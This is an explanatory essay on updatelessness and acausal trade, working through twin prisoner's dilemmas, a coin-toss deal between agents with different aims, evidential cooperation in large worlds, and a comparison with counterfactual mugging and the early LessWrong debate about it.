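# Updatelessness and keeping an acausal deal after learning one's own position

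## What is an acausal deal, and what is a position in it?

An acausal deal, usually called acausal trade in the literature, is an arrangement in which two agents help each other because their choices are linked, although neither can contact the other or affect what the other does. The agents might live too far apart for any signal to pass between them. Or only one of them might be able to act, while the other would have been able to if some chance event had gone differently. Nobody enforces the deal, and neither agent can check that the other did its part.

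Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, gives a reason to take this more seriously than those who treat it as an idle puzzle. The universe is probably very large or infinite, in which case it probably contains agents who think much as humans do but want different things. If their choices are correlated with ours, each side could gain by giving some weight to what the other wants.

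Updatelessness matters when an agent learns its own position in the deal. Suppose two agents can both gain, on average, if whichever of them turns out to be able to help the other does so. One of them then learns that it is the helper and will get nothing back. An updateless agent still follows the rule that looked best before it learned this. A more usual kind of agent decides again using what it now knows, and by then the deal may look like a loss.

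### Twins in separate rooms

The standard example of linked choices is a prisoner's dilemma between twins. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses a version in which an agent and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms and cannot communicate. Each must cooperate or defect, and cares only about her own winnings.

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | $1,000,000 each | Agent $0, twin $1,001,000 |
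| **Agent defects** | Agent $1,001,000, twin $0 | $1,000 each |

Both twins know that they reason in the same way and from the same considerations. If that is right, they will make the same choice unless one of them slips, so they will end up in the top left or bottom right cell and not in either of the mismatched ones.

Nothing has to pass between the rooms for this to hold. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the situation to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Both will show 7336 when someone enters 6288 + 1048, even if they differ in design and no wire connects them, so anyone who reads one display knows what is on the other. This match is not a coincidence, unlike the matching colour of two calculators that both happen to be pink. If the owner of one pink calculator had bought a green one instead, the other would still be pink.

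Such a link is called dependence, and it can be causal, evidential or logical. The link is causal when a scribe copies down what a calculator shows. An evidential link means only that one choice is a sign of the other. The two sums are linked logically because both results follow from the same arithmetic. Twins who run the same decision procedure have a logical link, and so an evidential one too.

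Someone with an accurate model of how an agent decides has, in effect, a copy of her decision procedure, which can serve the same purpose as a twin. The LessWrong wiki's entry on *acausal trade* uses this to extend the idea to agents with different aims and different minds, so long as each can predict the other well. A good enough predictor would not settle on helping an agent who would back out at the last moment, because it would foresee the backing out. Treutlein thinks that deals resting on mutual simulation are probably feasible only for superhuman AI systems, whereas humans might manage deals that rest on similarity, though he also doubts that there is a principled line between the two.

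### Three theories of choice

Whether the twins should cooperate depends on what an agent ought to be comparing when she compares her options. Three theories matter here.

Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act with the best expected causal effects. Nothing the agent does in her room affects her twin, so she treats the probability that the twin cooperates as a fixed number, p. Cooperating brings her p × $1,000,000 on average, and defecting brings $1,000 more, whatever p is. She and her twin therefore both defect, and each gets $1,000. Lewis accepted this conclusion in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979), holding that it is rational to defect "no matter how much alike the two partners may be".

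Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the act that would be the best news to learn she had performed. If she cooperates, her twin almost certainly has too, so she should expect to win a million dollars. She should expect only a thousand if she defects, so she cooperates.

Evidential decision theory can recommend cooperating even when the two agents are far from perfectly alike. Let q be the probability that the two choose alike, whichever choice the agent makes. The expected value of cooperating is then q × $1,000,000, and that of defecting is $1,001,000 − q × $1,000,000. Cooperating is worth more when q exceeds 0.5005. Lewis calculated this threshold and concluded that an ordinary fellow prisoner, though a poor replica of oneself, might well be similar enough for evidential and causal decision theory to recommend different choices.

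Under Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory (FDT), the agent chooses as if she were setting the output of her decision procedure wherever that procedure is run or predicted. Her twin runs the same procedure, so she treats her options as both cooperating, which gets her a million, or both defecting, which gets her a thousand. She therefore cooperates, as she would under EDT.

EDT and FDT differ when a correlation has nothing to do with anyone's reasoning, as with the pink calculators. Yudkowsky and Soares use an old example in which a lesion causes people to love smoking and, separately, causes lung cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. On the usual reading, an EDT agent refrains because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. (Some defenders of EDT argue that a careful version of the theory avoids this conclusion.) An FDT agent smokes, because the lesion does not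 run or predict her decision procedure and so does not depend on the procedure's output.

FDT has its own drawback. An agent using it must work out what else would be different if a fixed mathematical function had a different output, which is a bit like asking what would follow if 6288 + 1048 were not 7336. The answer is easy to guess in the twin case, but there is no accepted general method. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) say in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* that nobody can yet explain, even in principle, how an FDT agent would find out what it needs to know.

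### Finding something out first

MacDermott and colleagues point out that updatelessness makes no difference to what the twins do, because they observe nothing before they choose and so have nothing to ignore. Deals get harder when a party has to act after observing something.

An agent's prior is the set of probabilities it holds before making a given observation. Updating means replacing those with probabilities conditional on what it has observed. For example, you give heads a probability of one half before a fair coin toss, and a probability of one once you see heads. Judging something ex ante means judging it by the prior.

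A policy is a rule that assigns an act to every observation the agent might make. "Take the umbrella if it is raining, leave it if it is dry" is a policy, while taking the umbrella is an act. With two possible observations and two possible acts, there are four policies, including the two that prescribe the same act either way. An agent can compare policies ex ante, before it observes anything, by how well each would do on average across the observations it might make. The best policy by this measure can prescribe a different act from the one that looks best after the observation, and the later argument about acausal deals depends largely on this difference.

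An agent's position is its place in the deal, especially whether it is in the circumstances where it gives or those where it receives. The return payment is what the other party does for it in exchange. Treutlein's model uses a broader notion, a player's type, which covers both what the player values and what situation it is in. A player who learns its own type updates its beliefs about everyone else's. A position covers only the situation. The agent knows from the start what it values, and later learns whether it has anything to give.

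### The coin deal

In a simple example, agent A wants forests planted, agent B wants telescopes built, and neither cares about the other's aim. Someone tosses a fair coin once. If it lands heads, A gets 100 units of money and B gets nothing; if tails, B gets the 100 units and A gets nothing. Only one of these outcomes is real, and A and B have no contact before or after the toss.

Both aims have diminishing returns. A values n units spent on forests at √n, no matter who spends them, and B values telescopes in the same way. Spending all 100 units on one aim is therefore worth 10 to the agent who has that aim, and the first 50 units provide about 7.07 of that.

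Without a deal, if the coin lands heads, A spends everything on forests, which is worth 10 to A. If it lands tails, B spends everything on telescopes, which is worth nothing to A. Before learning how the coin landed, A expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, and so does B.

Now suppose that whoever gets the money gives half of it to the other's aim. Fifty units go to forests whichever way the coin lands, so A always gets √50 ≈ 7.07, and B does equally well. Each goes from an expected 5 to a certain 7.07, a rise of about 41 per cent, although the total amount of money is the same. Compared with having no deal, A loses 2.93 after heads and gains 7.07 after tails.

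Smaller gifts produce part of the gain. If the agent with the money gives away x units, A's expectation is ½√(100 − x) + ½√x.

| Units given to the other's aim | Worth to A after heads | Worth to A after tails | A's expectation ex ante |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.00 | 0.00 | 5.00 |
| 1 | 9.95 | 1.00 | 5.47 |
| 10 | 9.49 | 3.16 | 6.32 |
| 25 | 8.66 | 5.00 | 6.83 |
| 50 | 7.07 | 7.07 | 7.07 |
| 75 | 5.00 | 8.66 | 6.83 |

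The first unit produces the largest net gain, because the giver loses 0.05 and the other side gains 1. With each further unit, the giver loses a little more and the other side gains a little less, until the loss and the gain are equal at 50 units.

The gain from the deal depends on the square root. If A valued money spent on forests one for one, it would expect 50 with or without the deal and have no reason to make it. Treutlein works through a similar two-party model and finds larger gains with logarithmic returns, which diminish faster, than with square roots. A deal can also create a gain when agents' resources don't match their needs. The entry on *acausal trade* gives the example of one agent that mostly needs time and another that mostly needs space, with chance deciding which is abundant where each agent is. An agent that needs time but lands somewhere with plenty of space can do little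 for itself but a lot for the other. Outside acausal settings, Tomasik (2013) argues similarly in *Gains from Trade through Compromise* that rivals for power may both do better in expectation by compromising than by fighting a winner-takes-all contest.

The arithmetic so far has assumed that both parties do the same thing, which requires a link between A's choice after heads and B's choice after tails. We stipulate that A and B run the same decision procedure and differ only in their aims, so that each, if it gets the money, faces the mirror image of the other's problem. This assumes somewhat more than the twins case did, because the twins had exactly the same considerations. A sees heads and wants forests, while B would see tails and want telescopes, so the procedure has to treat the two situations as alike in everything that matters. Treutlein considers predicting a similar but not identical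 agent in a mirrored situation to be an open problem, and one made harder because the other agent is trying to make the same prediction. The coin deal avoids this problem by stipulating that the two choices go together.

*The Mad Scientist Decision Problem* is a published puzzle with nearly the same structure. A computer scientist named Alice has two AIs on her computer, identical except for their goals. One shares human values, and the other is a paperclip maximizer, whose only goal is to make paperclips. She flips a coin to decide which to start, it lands heads, and she starts the friendly one. Years later, the friendly AI learns about the coin flip and the paperclip maximizer that Alice never started.

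If A and B could meet before the toss and sign a binding contract, even a CDT agent would sign, because signing would cause the other side to pay. Ordinary insurance works this way, and Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* uses it to show why timing matters. A homeowner and an insurer can both improve their prospects by making a deal while the house is still standing, but not once lightning has struck. A and B have no such contract, and Treutlein's model deals with this by assuming that agents can commit themselves to the compromise and won't revise it when they learn more about their own situation. He says this is plausible if they can bind themselves, or if they never learn enough for it to matter.

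In the coin deal, A has not bound itself, and it learns everything there is to learn, including that the coin landed heads. A has 100 units and must decide whether to keep the deal, which means spending 50 of them on telescopes it doesn't want.

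## When does learning its position make an agent renege?

The outcome is worth 10 to A if A keeps all 100 units, and 7.07 if A spends 50 of them on telescopes. B's side of the deal was to pay for forests after tails, and A now knows that the coin landed heads. An updateful agent, one that chooses the best act by its updated probabilities, therefore keeps everything.

After seeing heads, A can still reason that whichever choice it makes, to pay or to keep the money, B would have made the same one after tails. Before the toss this mattered, because A gave tails a probability of one half, which put paying ahead by 7.07 to 5. Now A gives tails a probability of zero, so what B would have done no longer affects the result. Paying comes to 1 × 7.07 + 0 × 7.07 = 7.07, and keeping comes to 1 × 10 + 0 × 0 = 10.

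A smaller gift doesn't rescue the deal. An updateful A refuses to give even one unit, because it would lose 0.05 and get nothing.

A need not have lied or lost its nerve to renege. It may have sincerely wanted both sides to pay before the toss. Afterwards, it updated its probabilities in the ordinary way and chose the act with the highest expected utility.

B would do the same. It runs A's decision procedure, so after tails it would see its own 100 units, give heads a probability of zero and keep all the money. Suppose instead that B were willing to pay any partner who would have paid in its place. If it could predict A, it would foresee A keeping the money after heads, so it wouldn't pay either. In both cases nobody pays, and both parties get an expected 5 instead of the 7.07 they could have had. Both could predict this before the toss, and neither makes a mistake by its own standard at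 any point.

### A partner with nothing to give

The problem can arise even when the partner exists, because the partner may be unable to give anything in return. In the coin deal, B can exist whichever way the coin lands, but after heads it is poor. Spending fifty units on telescopes would advance B's aim, but A doesn't care about telescopes, and B has no money to spend on forests. The same is true in the puzzle of Alice's two AIs. If Alice had also started the paperclip maximizer, on a machine with no access to the outside world, the friendly AI would have a real partner but still get nothing in return.

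If B has a little money after heads, say 4 units, the two agents still can't both gain by swapping money. Both now spend in the same world, so forests get whatever A keeps plus whatever B sends. A gains only if it receives more than it gives, and then B loses. The original deal produced a gain by moving money from an outcome where an aim had plenty to one where it had none, which swapping money within a single outcome can't do.

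### Two regions, both real

The same deal can involve two places instead of two outcomes. A and B live in different regions of the universe, too far apart for any signal to pass between them, and each has 100 units in its own region. Both regions are real, and both agents know which one they are in. A wants forests in both regions, and values them at the square root of the total spent on forests in A's region plus the square root of the total spent on forests in B's. B values telescopes in the same way. As before, each agent can keep everything or spend half on what the other wants.

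If both keep, A gets 10 from its own region and nothing from B's. If both pay, A gets 7.07 from each region, or 14.14 in total. The table compares this with the coin deal after heads, where B's column shows what B would have done after tails.

| Worth to A | B pays | B keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Two regions, A pays** | 14.14 | 7.07 |
| **Two regions, A keeps** | 17.07 | 10.00 |
| **Coin landed heads, A pays** | 7.07 | 7.07 |
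| **Coin landed heads, A keeps** | 10.00 | 10.00 |

The two-region rows form a prisoner's dilemma like the one between the twins. Keeping is worth 2.93 more whatever B does, so a CDT agent keeps. An agent that takes linked choices into account ignores the cells where A and B choose differently, compares 14.14 with 10, and pays, even though it knows exactly where it is and what it has. In the coin rows the two columns are identical, so B's choice doesn't affect A's payoff and there is no prisoner's dilemma.

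The link between A's and B's choices has to be fairly strong for an even split to be worth paying. Let q be the probability that B does whatever A does. Paying is then worth 7.07 + 7.07q, and keeping is worth 10 + 7.07(1 − q), so paying is better when q is above about 0.707. The twins needed only 0.5005, because the million dollars they stood to gain was a thousand times what they gave up. A smaller gift also lowers the threshold here, to about 0.525 for a gift of one unit.

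The case for the deal also depends on A adding up value across regions. Suppose A cared instead about the square root of total forest spending everywhere. Mutual keeping would give √100 = 10, and mutual paying would give √(50 + 50), which is also 10. The deal would then gain A nothing, even if both regions were real and the choices perfectly linked. Treutlein assumes additive values for much of his analysis and acknowledges that this leaves out people who care about average happiness across the universe, or for whom some good has diminishing returns across the universe as a whole.

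His model also has a formal counterpart to A's reasoning. In an ordinary equilibrium, each player picks its best act while treating everyone else's acts as fixed, so if values are additive, each player serves only its own aims. Treutlein instead uses a dependency equilibrium, a concept he adapts from the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn. It is a joint set of beliefs about what everyone does, under which each player's act has the highest expected value given that the player does it. He proves that any outcome better for everyone than the ordinary equilibrium qualifies, including mutual paying in the two-region deal. Paying can therefore be consistent with sensible beliefs, but the proof doesn't show that real agents would hold them.

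### How much weight is enough

The two deals differ in whether the agent, when it chooses, still gives weight to the world where the return payment is made. Weight combines how likely the agent thinks a world is with how much it cares about what happens there. After learning that the coin landed heads, A gives the tails world no weight, whereas in the two-region deal it gives B's region as much weight as its own.

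In intermediate cases, A might doubt that B's region exists, or might care less about distant forests than about nearby ones. Let w be the weight A gives B's region relative to its own, and let d be the probability that B pays if A pays, minus the probability that B pays if A keeps. With an even split, A loses 2.93 and expects a return of 7.07 × w × d, so A pays if w × d is greater than about 0.414. Doubt about B's region and doubt about the link between the two choices reduce the expected return in the same way, and if either w or d is zero, A gains nothing by paying.

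A lower weight also makes the best gift smaller. If the link is perfect and each party assigns weight w to the other's region, the gift that suits them both best is 100w²/(1 + w²) units.

| Weight on the other region | Best gift, in units | Worth to each with the deal | Gain over keeping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 14.14 | 41% |
| 0.5 | 20 | 11.18 | 12% |
| 0.25 | 5.9 | 10.31 | 3% |
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 10.05 | 0.5% |
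| 0 | 0 | 10.00 | 0% |

Once the weight is low, halving it cuts the gain to about a quarter. Each party wants to give less, so the return is smaller, and it also counts for half as much. Treutlein finds this "double decrease" in his own model with square-root returns, where what varies is each type's belief that the other exists. With logarithmic returns, the gains shrink more slowly.

His general formula expresses the same dependence for any number of agents. A player's type, which covers its values and its circumstances, is t, and there are n players. The expected value for that player is

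u(t, t) + (n − 1) × Σ p(t′ | t) × u(t′, t),

where u(t′, t) is the value that a player of type t′ produces for a player of type t, and the sum runs over all types. The important term is p(t′ | t), the probability that some other player has type t′, given that this player has type t. These are updated probabilities. Treutlein's players already know what they want and what they have when they work out whether a compromise is worth it, and a type to which they give probability zero cannot benefit them.

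In those terms, after heads A has learned its type and knows that the type it hoped to trade with, a B with money, has probability zero. Treutlein assumes that agents stick to a compromise whatever they later learn. That assumption would keep A in the deal, but only by ruling out the change of mind in question.

### Cooperation across a large universe

The two-region deal is a small example of evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL). *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) set out the idea under an earlier name, multiverse-wide superrationality. "Superrationality" is Douglas Hofstadter's word for cooperating because others who reason as you do will reach the same answer.

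Oesterheld starts from a game adapted from Hofstadter. Twenty people each get a letter asking them to reply C or D without consulting one another. Sending C gives each of the other 19 players $2, while sending D gives the sender $5. Everyone gets $38 if they all send C, but only $5 if they all send D. He argues that when the players think alike, sending C makes it more likely that the others send C as well.

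He then moves the game to a universe with many civilisations. In this version, you care only about reducing suffering and live in a world where little remains. You could reduce it further, which is worth 1 to you, or do something worth 100 to agents elsewhere who care about other things, such as art. Somewhere else, an agent who cares about art lives in a world full of both art and misery, and could relieve much of the misery with little loss to her own aims. If you and she think alike, your helping her aims is evidence that she helps yours.

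You and the other agent each know your own values and what your own world is like. The deal survives this knowledge because she is real and you care about suffering in her world. Oesterheld's account does require your decisions to be linked, and he argues that agents with different values can still make this sort of decision in similar ways.

The benefit doesn't have to come from the party you helped, either. Oesterheld holds that you should help like-minded agents who can do nothing in return, because your choice may be linked to the choices of others who can help you but whom you could never help. This matters for the penniless B because a large enough universe may contain many pairs like A and B, each with its own coin. When A sees heads, it learns nothing about the other tosses, so it still expects about half of them to have landed tails.

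Suppose that all these agents are linked and that A cares about forests everywhere. If there are N pairs, universal paying is worth 7.07 × N to A. Universal keeping is worth 10 from A's own pair and an expected 5 from each of the others. With one pair, A keeps, as before. With two it still keeps, since 15 is more than 14.14. With three pairs paying wins, by 21.21 to 20, and with a thousand it wins by about 7,071 to 5,005. So an updateful agent can have a reason to pay after heads, provided that enough other coins exist. (A coin is important here. If a digit of π had decided who got the money, the digit would be the same everywhere, and no pair using it could have had the other result.)

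That argument depends on a large universe, many agents who think alike, and concern for places nobody can visit. Research on ECL has also slowed somewhat. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which did part of the work, says in its *Overview* of the subject that ECL is not currently one of its research priorities.

### Learning what the others chose

Some information can lead an agent to break a deal even when its partners are real. Oesterheld illustrates this with a postal worker who has spent years reading the replies to Hofstadter's letters and can now predict them almost perfectly. You arrive with a card marked C. The worker tells you that 18 of the other 19 players will send D and one will send C, and gives you the chance to change your answer.

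If you stay with C you get $2, and if you switch to D you get $7. Your own choice is no longer useful evidence about the others, because you already have much better evidence. The same would be true if the news were good. If the worker had promised that all 19 would send C, you would get $38 by cooperating and $43 by defecting. The worker tells every player something of this kind, so nearly everyone defects. Each player can gain $5 by using the information, but together they end up far worse off than if the worker had told them nothing.

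In the postal worker case, w from the earlier condition stays the same, but d falls to nearly zero. The other players' payments still go to a real bank account that you care about, but your reply no longer tells you anything about them. Seeing the coin land heads leaves d unchanged but reduces w to zero, because the world where the return payment would be made no longer has any weight. Oesterheld treats the two cases separately, as harmful knowledge about other agents and harmful knowledge about the environment.

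Learning what others chose could be a serious obstacle for ECL if some partners are far more capable than humans. A distant superintelligence might already know what people on Earth do. It would then treat our choices as fixed, and its own choice could give it no new evidence about them. Lukas Finnveden wrote in 2023 about when and why such knowledge might destroy the link between distant agents.

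An updateless agent could stay in such a deal, since it follows the policy that was best before it learned its position. *Commenting on MSR, Part 2*, a post about ECL written for CLR, argues in a draft that an updateless agent would go on cooperating after seeing the other party's decision, if their similarity was a strong enough reason to cooperate in the first place. Its partners might therefore include some agents whose conduct it has already observed, as well as agents who exist only in outcomes that did not happen. A comment under *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, a LessWrong post, argues that an updateless agent doesn't have to refuse to learn things, because it can take in information without losing coordination with the versions of itself that would have seen something else.

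### Learning that one is the richer party

In the deals so far, the parties have had equal resources, but real partners usually won't. The published version of the post, CLR's *Commenting on MSR, Part 2*, lists many ways they could differ, including how common their values are, how easy those values are to serve, how much expertise they have and how advanced their civilisations are. An agent that learns it is stronger in one of these ways may stay in the deal but insist on better terms.

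In the two-region example, if B had only 4 units in its region while A still had 100, and each gave half, A would get √50 from its own region and √2 from B's, or 8.49 in total. A would get 10 by keeping everything, so an updateful A turns down the even split. It would still accept a deal in which it gives less. If A gives 26 units and B gives 2, A gets just over 10 and B gets about 6.5, compared with 2 without a deal.

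Neither agent would have asked for those terms before learning which of them would be rich. With even chances of being rich or poor, an agent expects 6 from no deal, about 8.3 from a deal in which the rich agent gives 26, and 8.49 from the even split. An updateless agent chooses by these expected values, so it gives 50 units even after learning that it is rich, whereas an updateful agent gives at most 26.

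In an ordinary ECL compromise, each participant must expect to gain, given its own updated beliefs. Oesterheld wants all participants to maximise the same weighted sum of everyone's values, with weights chosen so that they all gain equally. Treutlein agrees about the shared sum but objects to choosing the weights by rescaling everyone's values to a common measure, because that can leave some participants worse off than with no compromise.

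An updateless compromise accepts that some participants will know they are worse off. The draft of *Commenting on MSR, Part 2* illustrates why such a compromise is attractive with two brothers sharing a pizza. Normally they would take half each. But suppose one is hungrier and likes pizza more, and it could as easily have been the other. Before knowing which it would be, both would have preferred a rule giving the hungrier brother the larger share. An updateless brother sticks to the rule even if he turns out to be the less hungry one.

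The draft is sceptical about using this for ECL. It doubts that people could keep such a commitment after learning that they were on the losing side, and it points out that people tend to have some idea of their position from the start. If I commit because I suspect that I'll do well out of the rule, I can't expect someone with the opposite suspicion to commit too. In the last example, an agent that already put its chance of being the rich one above about 81 per cent would prefer no deal to the even split, so it would have no reason to adopt the updateless rule. Updatelessness brings in extra partners only if they are choosing from a similar state of ignorance, and it isn't obvious which state that should be.

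An agent can also spoil an unequal deal in a more ordinary way, by what the post calls "superrationalizing", which means following a different rule from the one you think you are following. The post's example is a group whose priorities most other groups happen to share. Its members tell themselves that a rough approach will do and that everyone can just work on whatever is popular, which suits them very well. They assume that everyone else will be equally rough, but groups with unpopular priorities don't have the same reason to be. An agent that bends the rule in its own favour should expect its partners to do the same.

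### Branches of a quantum coin

On the Everett interpretation of quantum mechanics, also called the many-worlds interpretation, every possible result of a quantum measurement happens, each in its own branch of reality. If a quantum measurement decides who gets the money, A receives it in one branch and B in another. The coin deal is then a version of the two-region deal, because both branches are real and have no further contact.

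When A sees heads, it learns which branch it is in, but it doesn't learn that the tails branch is missing. If A cares about both branches in proportion to their weights of one half each, the figures from before the toss (7.07 for paying and 5 for keeping) still hold afterward, so an updateful A that takes linked choices into account pays.

All this depends on the interpretation being right and on quantum events deciding the toss. If ordinary physical causes had already determined long before the toss how the coin would land, it might land the other way in hardly any branches. An agent that is only partly convinced that both conditions hold would give the tails branch less weight and prefer a smaller gift.

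According to Oesterheld, CDT agents can also use commitments to get a weak version of ECL if the Everett interpretation is true. He describes a CDT agent who learns that a reliable predictor will copy her overnight and make the copies play the donation game the next day. Once the copies exist, she can't affect what they do, so she would defect. But tonight she can still affect all of them, because they will all be copied from her. If she can make herself into someone who cooperates, by self-hypnosis for instance, she causes every copy to cooperate. He adds that such commitments don't extend to agents who are already separate from her, which rules out most ECL.

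In this version, A could settle what it does in every later branch by committing itself before a quantum toss. That would cause A to pay after heads, but not cause B to pay after tails. A CDT agent would still need a contract, or some other way to cause B to pay, before it had any reason to commit.

### Agents who care only about their own world

An agent gains nothing from having real partners if it doesn't care what happens where they live. If A wants forests only in its own region, a forest in B's region is worth nothing to it. A then gets 10 if it keeps what it has and 7.07 if it pays, just as if the coin had landed heads. Oesterheld accordingly lists caring about the wider multiverse as one precondition for the kind of cooperation he describes.

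A and B must each care about what happens in the other's region, because otherwise neither would value what the other does there. An agent that wants less suffering anywhere can take part, but one that only wants to eat ice cream cannot, because nobody in another region can give it any.

An agent that cares only about its own region can still gain from a deal if it doesn't yet know which region it is in. Suppose there are two regions, each with an A and a B. In the first, A has 100 units and B has none. In the second, B has 100 and A has none. Each A cares only about forests in its own region. An A that thinks it is equally likely to be in either region expects 5 if everyone with money keeps it and 7.07 if everyone with money pays half. This is the coin deal with uncertainty about location in place of the coin.

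When the richer A learns which region it is in, it no longer has a reason to pay. The other A still exists and would be 7.07 better off under the deal, but the richer A gives no weight to forests in that region. An updateful agent therefore keeps all 100 units, while an updateless agent pays 50 because it chooses as it would have before learning its region.

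## How far does the deal resemble counterfactual mugging?

After heads, A must decide whether to give up something real for the sake of an outcome that didn't happen. Counterfactual mugging is the best-known problem that involves this kind of choice, and much of the writing on updatelessness begins with it. Its arithmetic is close to the coin deal's, but only one person makes a choice in the mugging.

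### Omega's offer

Nesov (2009) set out the problem in *Counterfactual Mugging*, a LessWrong post. Omega, an imaginary being that predicts people's choices and never lies, tells you that it has just tossed a fair coin. The coin landed tails, so Omega asks you for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, provided it had predicted that you would pay the $100 after tails.

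You have one decision to make, which is whether to pay when Omega asks. Ex ante, a policy of paying is worth

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950,

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. But you already know that the coin landed tails. If you pay now, you lose $100, and you will never see the $10,000 whatever you do.

Paying can be the better policy even if Omega predicts imperfectly. Since $100 is one per cent of $10,000, paying is better if being someone who pays raises your chance of getting the $10,000 after heads by more than one percentage point.

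Nesov rules out some easier reasons for paying. You hear about the game only after the toss, so you couldn't have committed to paying beforehand, for instance by signing a contract that would cost you $1,000 if you refused. You will never meet Omega again. And the coin lands the same way in almost every Everett branch, so you can't pay to benefit other branches, as A could after a quantum toss.

A commenter under the post tried to bring the problem closer to ordinary life. A company is selling $100 tickets for a $10,000 prize, and one of the last two will win. While you are out, your friend Bob buys one of them for you. It loses, and Bob asks for his $100 back. One person replied that you owe him the money. Another pointed out that you will see Bob again, so paying him may just be an investment in the friendship. In Nesov's problem there is no friendship to consider, and the prize depends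 on whether you would pay after a loss, which nothing in Bob's story requires.

### Who thought of it

The post started a long argument. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* (July 2009) calls it "the biggest hornet's nest I've ever seen on LW".

In the same month, Yudkowsky (2009) listed the mugging in *Timeless Decision Theory* among the problems that his theory of that name couldn't solve. He was sure that paying was right, because an agent that expected to face many such problems would change itself so that it pays. But he had no general method that produced this answer, since by the time Omega asks for payment, the agent already knows it won't get the reward.

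Yudkowsky at first credited counterfactual mugging to Gary Drescher, whose book *Good and Real* contains a related problem. Drescher starts from Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts $1 million in a closed box only if it expects you to take that box and leave a further $1,000 behind. In Drescher's version, the box is transparent and the predictor occasionally makes mistakes. The predictor puts the million in the box only if it expects you to leave the $1,000 whether you see the box full or empty. Drescher argues that you should leave the $1,000 even when you see that the box is empty.

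Yudkowsky corrected the credit in his post, but the question came up again after Wei Dai published *Towards a New Decision Theory* that August (2009). Dai described an agent that scores each possible output by its consequences under both results of the coin flip, and keeps counting both after learning how the coin landed. Yudkowsky congratulated him on perhaps solving one of the open problems, and again named Drescher, with a question mark, as the source of the mugging. Dai answered that both the problem and the updateless solution were Nesov's. He took credit only for understanding Nesov's idea and explaining it more clearly, and he advised Nesov to write longer posts, because readers almost needed to have had the idea already to follow him.

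Drescher then said that he and Nesov had both argued for using the coin's original probabilities, and that Nesov's version made the point more simply. Nesov said he had designed the mugging to show where not updating works well, though he didn't think the idea was very new. He saw it as ordinary expected-value maximisation applied to a whole strategy instead of to single acts. Within days, Yudkowsky wrote in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009) that Nesov and Dai might have solved one of his problems. The mugging may also have an earlier inventor, as a comment under Nesov's post traces much the same problem to someone named Korff, whose work the philosopher Kenny Easwaran had described in 2007.

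You pay after tails in Nesov's version of counterfactual mugging, but after heads in Yudkowsky's and Dai's. Yudkowsky also raises the sums to $1,000 and $1,000,000. This section follows Nesov's version, so someone who would pay when asked loses $100 after tails and gains $10,000 after heads. In the coin deal, though, A pays after heads.

### The two problems side by side

| | Counterfactual mugging | Coin deal |
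|---|---|---|
| **Who has to pay** | You, after tails | A, after heads |
| **What paying costs the payer** | $100 | 2.93 |
| **Who gets the payment** | Omega, which has no stake | B, who wants telescopes |
| **Who gains because the payer would pay** | You, after heads | A, after tails |
| **What the return payment is worth** | $10,000 | 7.07 |
| **What links the two** | Omega's prediction | A and B run the same decision procedure |
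| **What spoils the arrangement** | You learn that the coin landed tails | A learns that the coin landed heads |
| **Paying against not paying, ex ante** | $4,950 against $0 | 7.07 against 5 |

The earlier condition for an even split also applies to the coin deal, so w × d (the weight on the other outcome times the strength of the link) must be greater than 0.414. In the mugging, the product only has to be greater than 0.01, because the return is a hundred times the cost. Before the toss, w is 1 in both problems, because the two results are equally likely. Once an updateful agent sees the coin, w is zero, and no return is large enough to make it pay in either problem.

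So an agent that refuses to pay Omega because the heads outcome didn't happen will renege on the coin deal for the same reason. But an agent that pays Omega won't necessarily pay B.

### Two choosers instead of one

In the mugging, Omega makes the return payment under a rule it has already adopted, and you can rely on it because Omega is honest. In the coin deal, B would have to decide whether to make the return payment after tails, when B would be as tempted to keep the money as A is now. Each agent plays roughly the role for the other that Omega plays for you, except that each also has something to lose.

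Ex ante, this makes the coin deal a prisoner's dilemma. The table gives A's expectation before the toss.

| | B would pay after tails | B would keep after tails |
|---|---|---|
| **A would pay after heads** | 7.07 | 3.54 |
| **A would keep after heads** | 8.54 | 5.00 |

If A follows a policy of paying and B turns out to be updateful, A expects 3.54, which is worse than no deal. Being updateless therefore doesn't commit A to paying every partner. For an even split, A needs a probability above 0.707 that B does whatever A does, the same threshold as in the two-region deal. In counterfactual mugging, by contrast, an Omega that is right 51 per cent of the time is reliable enough.

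In one puzzle, you have no evidence that your choice is linked to the other party's. Omega kidnaps you and an alien, and tosses a coin to decide which of you gets to choose. You win the toss. You can let the alien die and go home unharmed, or you can lose an arm and both of you go home. Neither of you will remember anything afterwards, and you have no idea what the alien values or what it would have done in your place. The case resembles counterfactual mugging in that you would want the alien to give up a limb for you if it had won. But Omega hasn't told you that the alien would choose as you do. You may still have a moral reason to save it, but you have no reason to think that your sacrifice makes it more likely that the alien would have saved you.

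The deal also requires odds that favour both parties. In counterfactual mugging, you should want to be someone who pays Omega as long as the chance of heads is greater than 1 in 101, and nobody else's opinion of the bet matters. A and B can both gain from an even split only if the chance of heads is between about 29 and 71 per cent. At 80 per cent, A expects 8 without a deal and 7.07 with an even split, so A would insist on giving less, while B would gladly accept it.

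*A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* (Dai, 2012) combines the two differences, a second chooser and a second set of values, in one example. You are a paperclip maximizer. Omega tells you that it has given you control of a universe that can produce either 10¹⁰ paperclips or 10²⁰ staples. Had a certain digit of π been different, it would have given a staples maximizer control of a universe that could produce either 10²⁰ paperclips or 10¹⁰ staples. (Using a digit of π raises a further difficulty about what it means not to know it.) The staples maximizer now asks you to hand over your universe. It points out that before you knew the digit, you would have preferred an even chance of 10²⁰ paperclips to an even chance of 10¹⁰.

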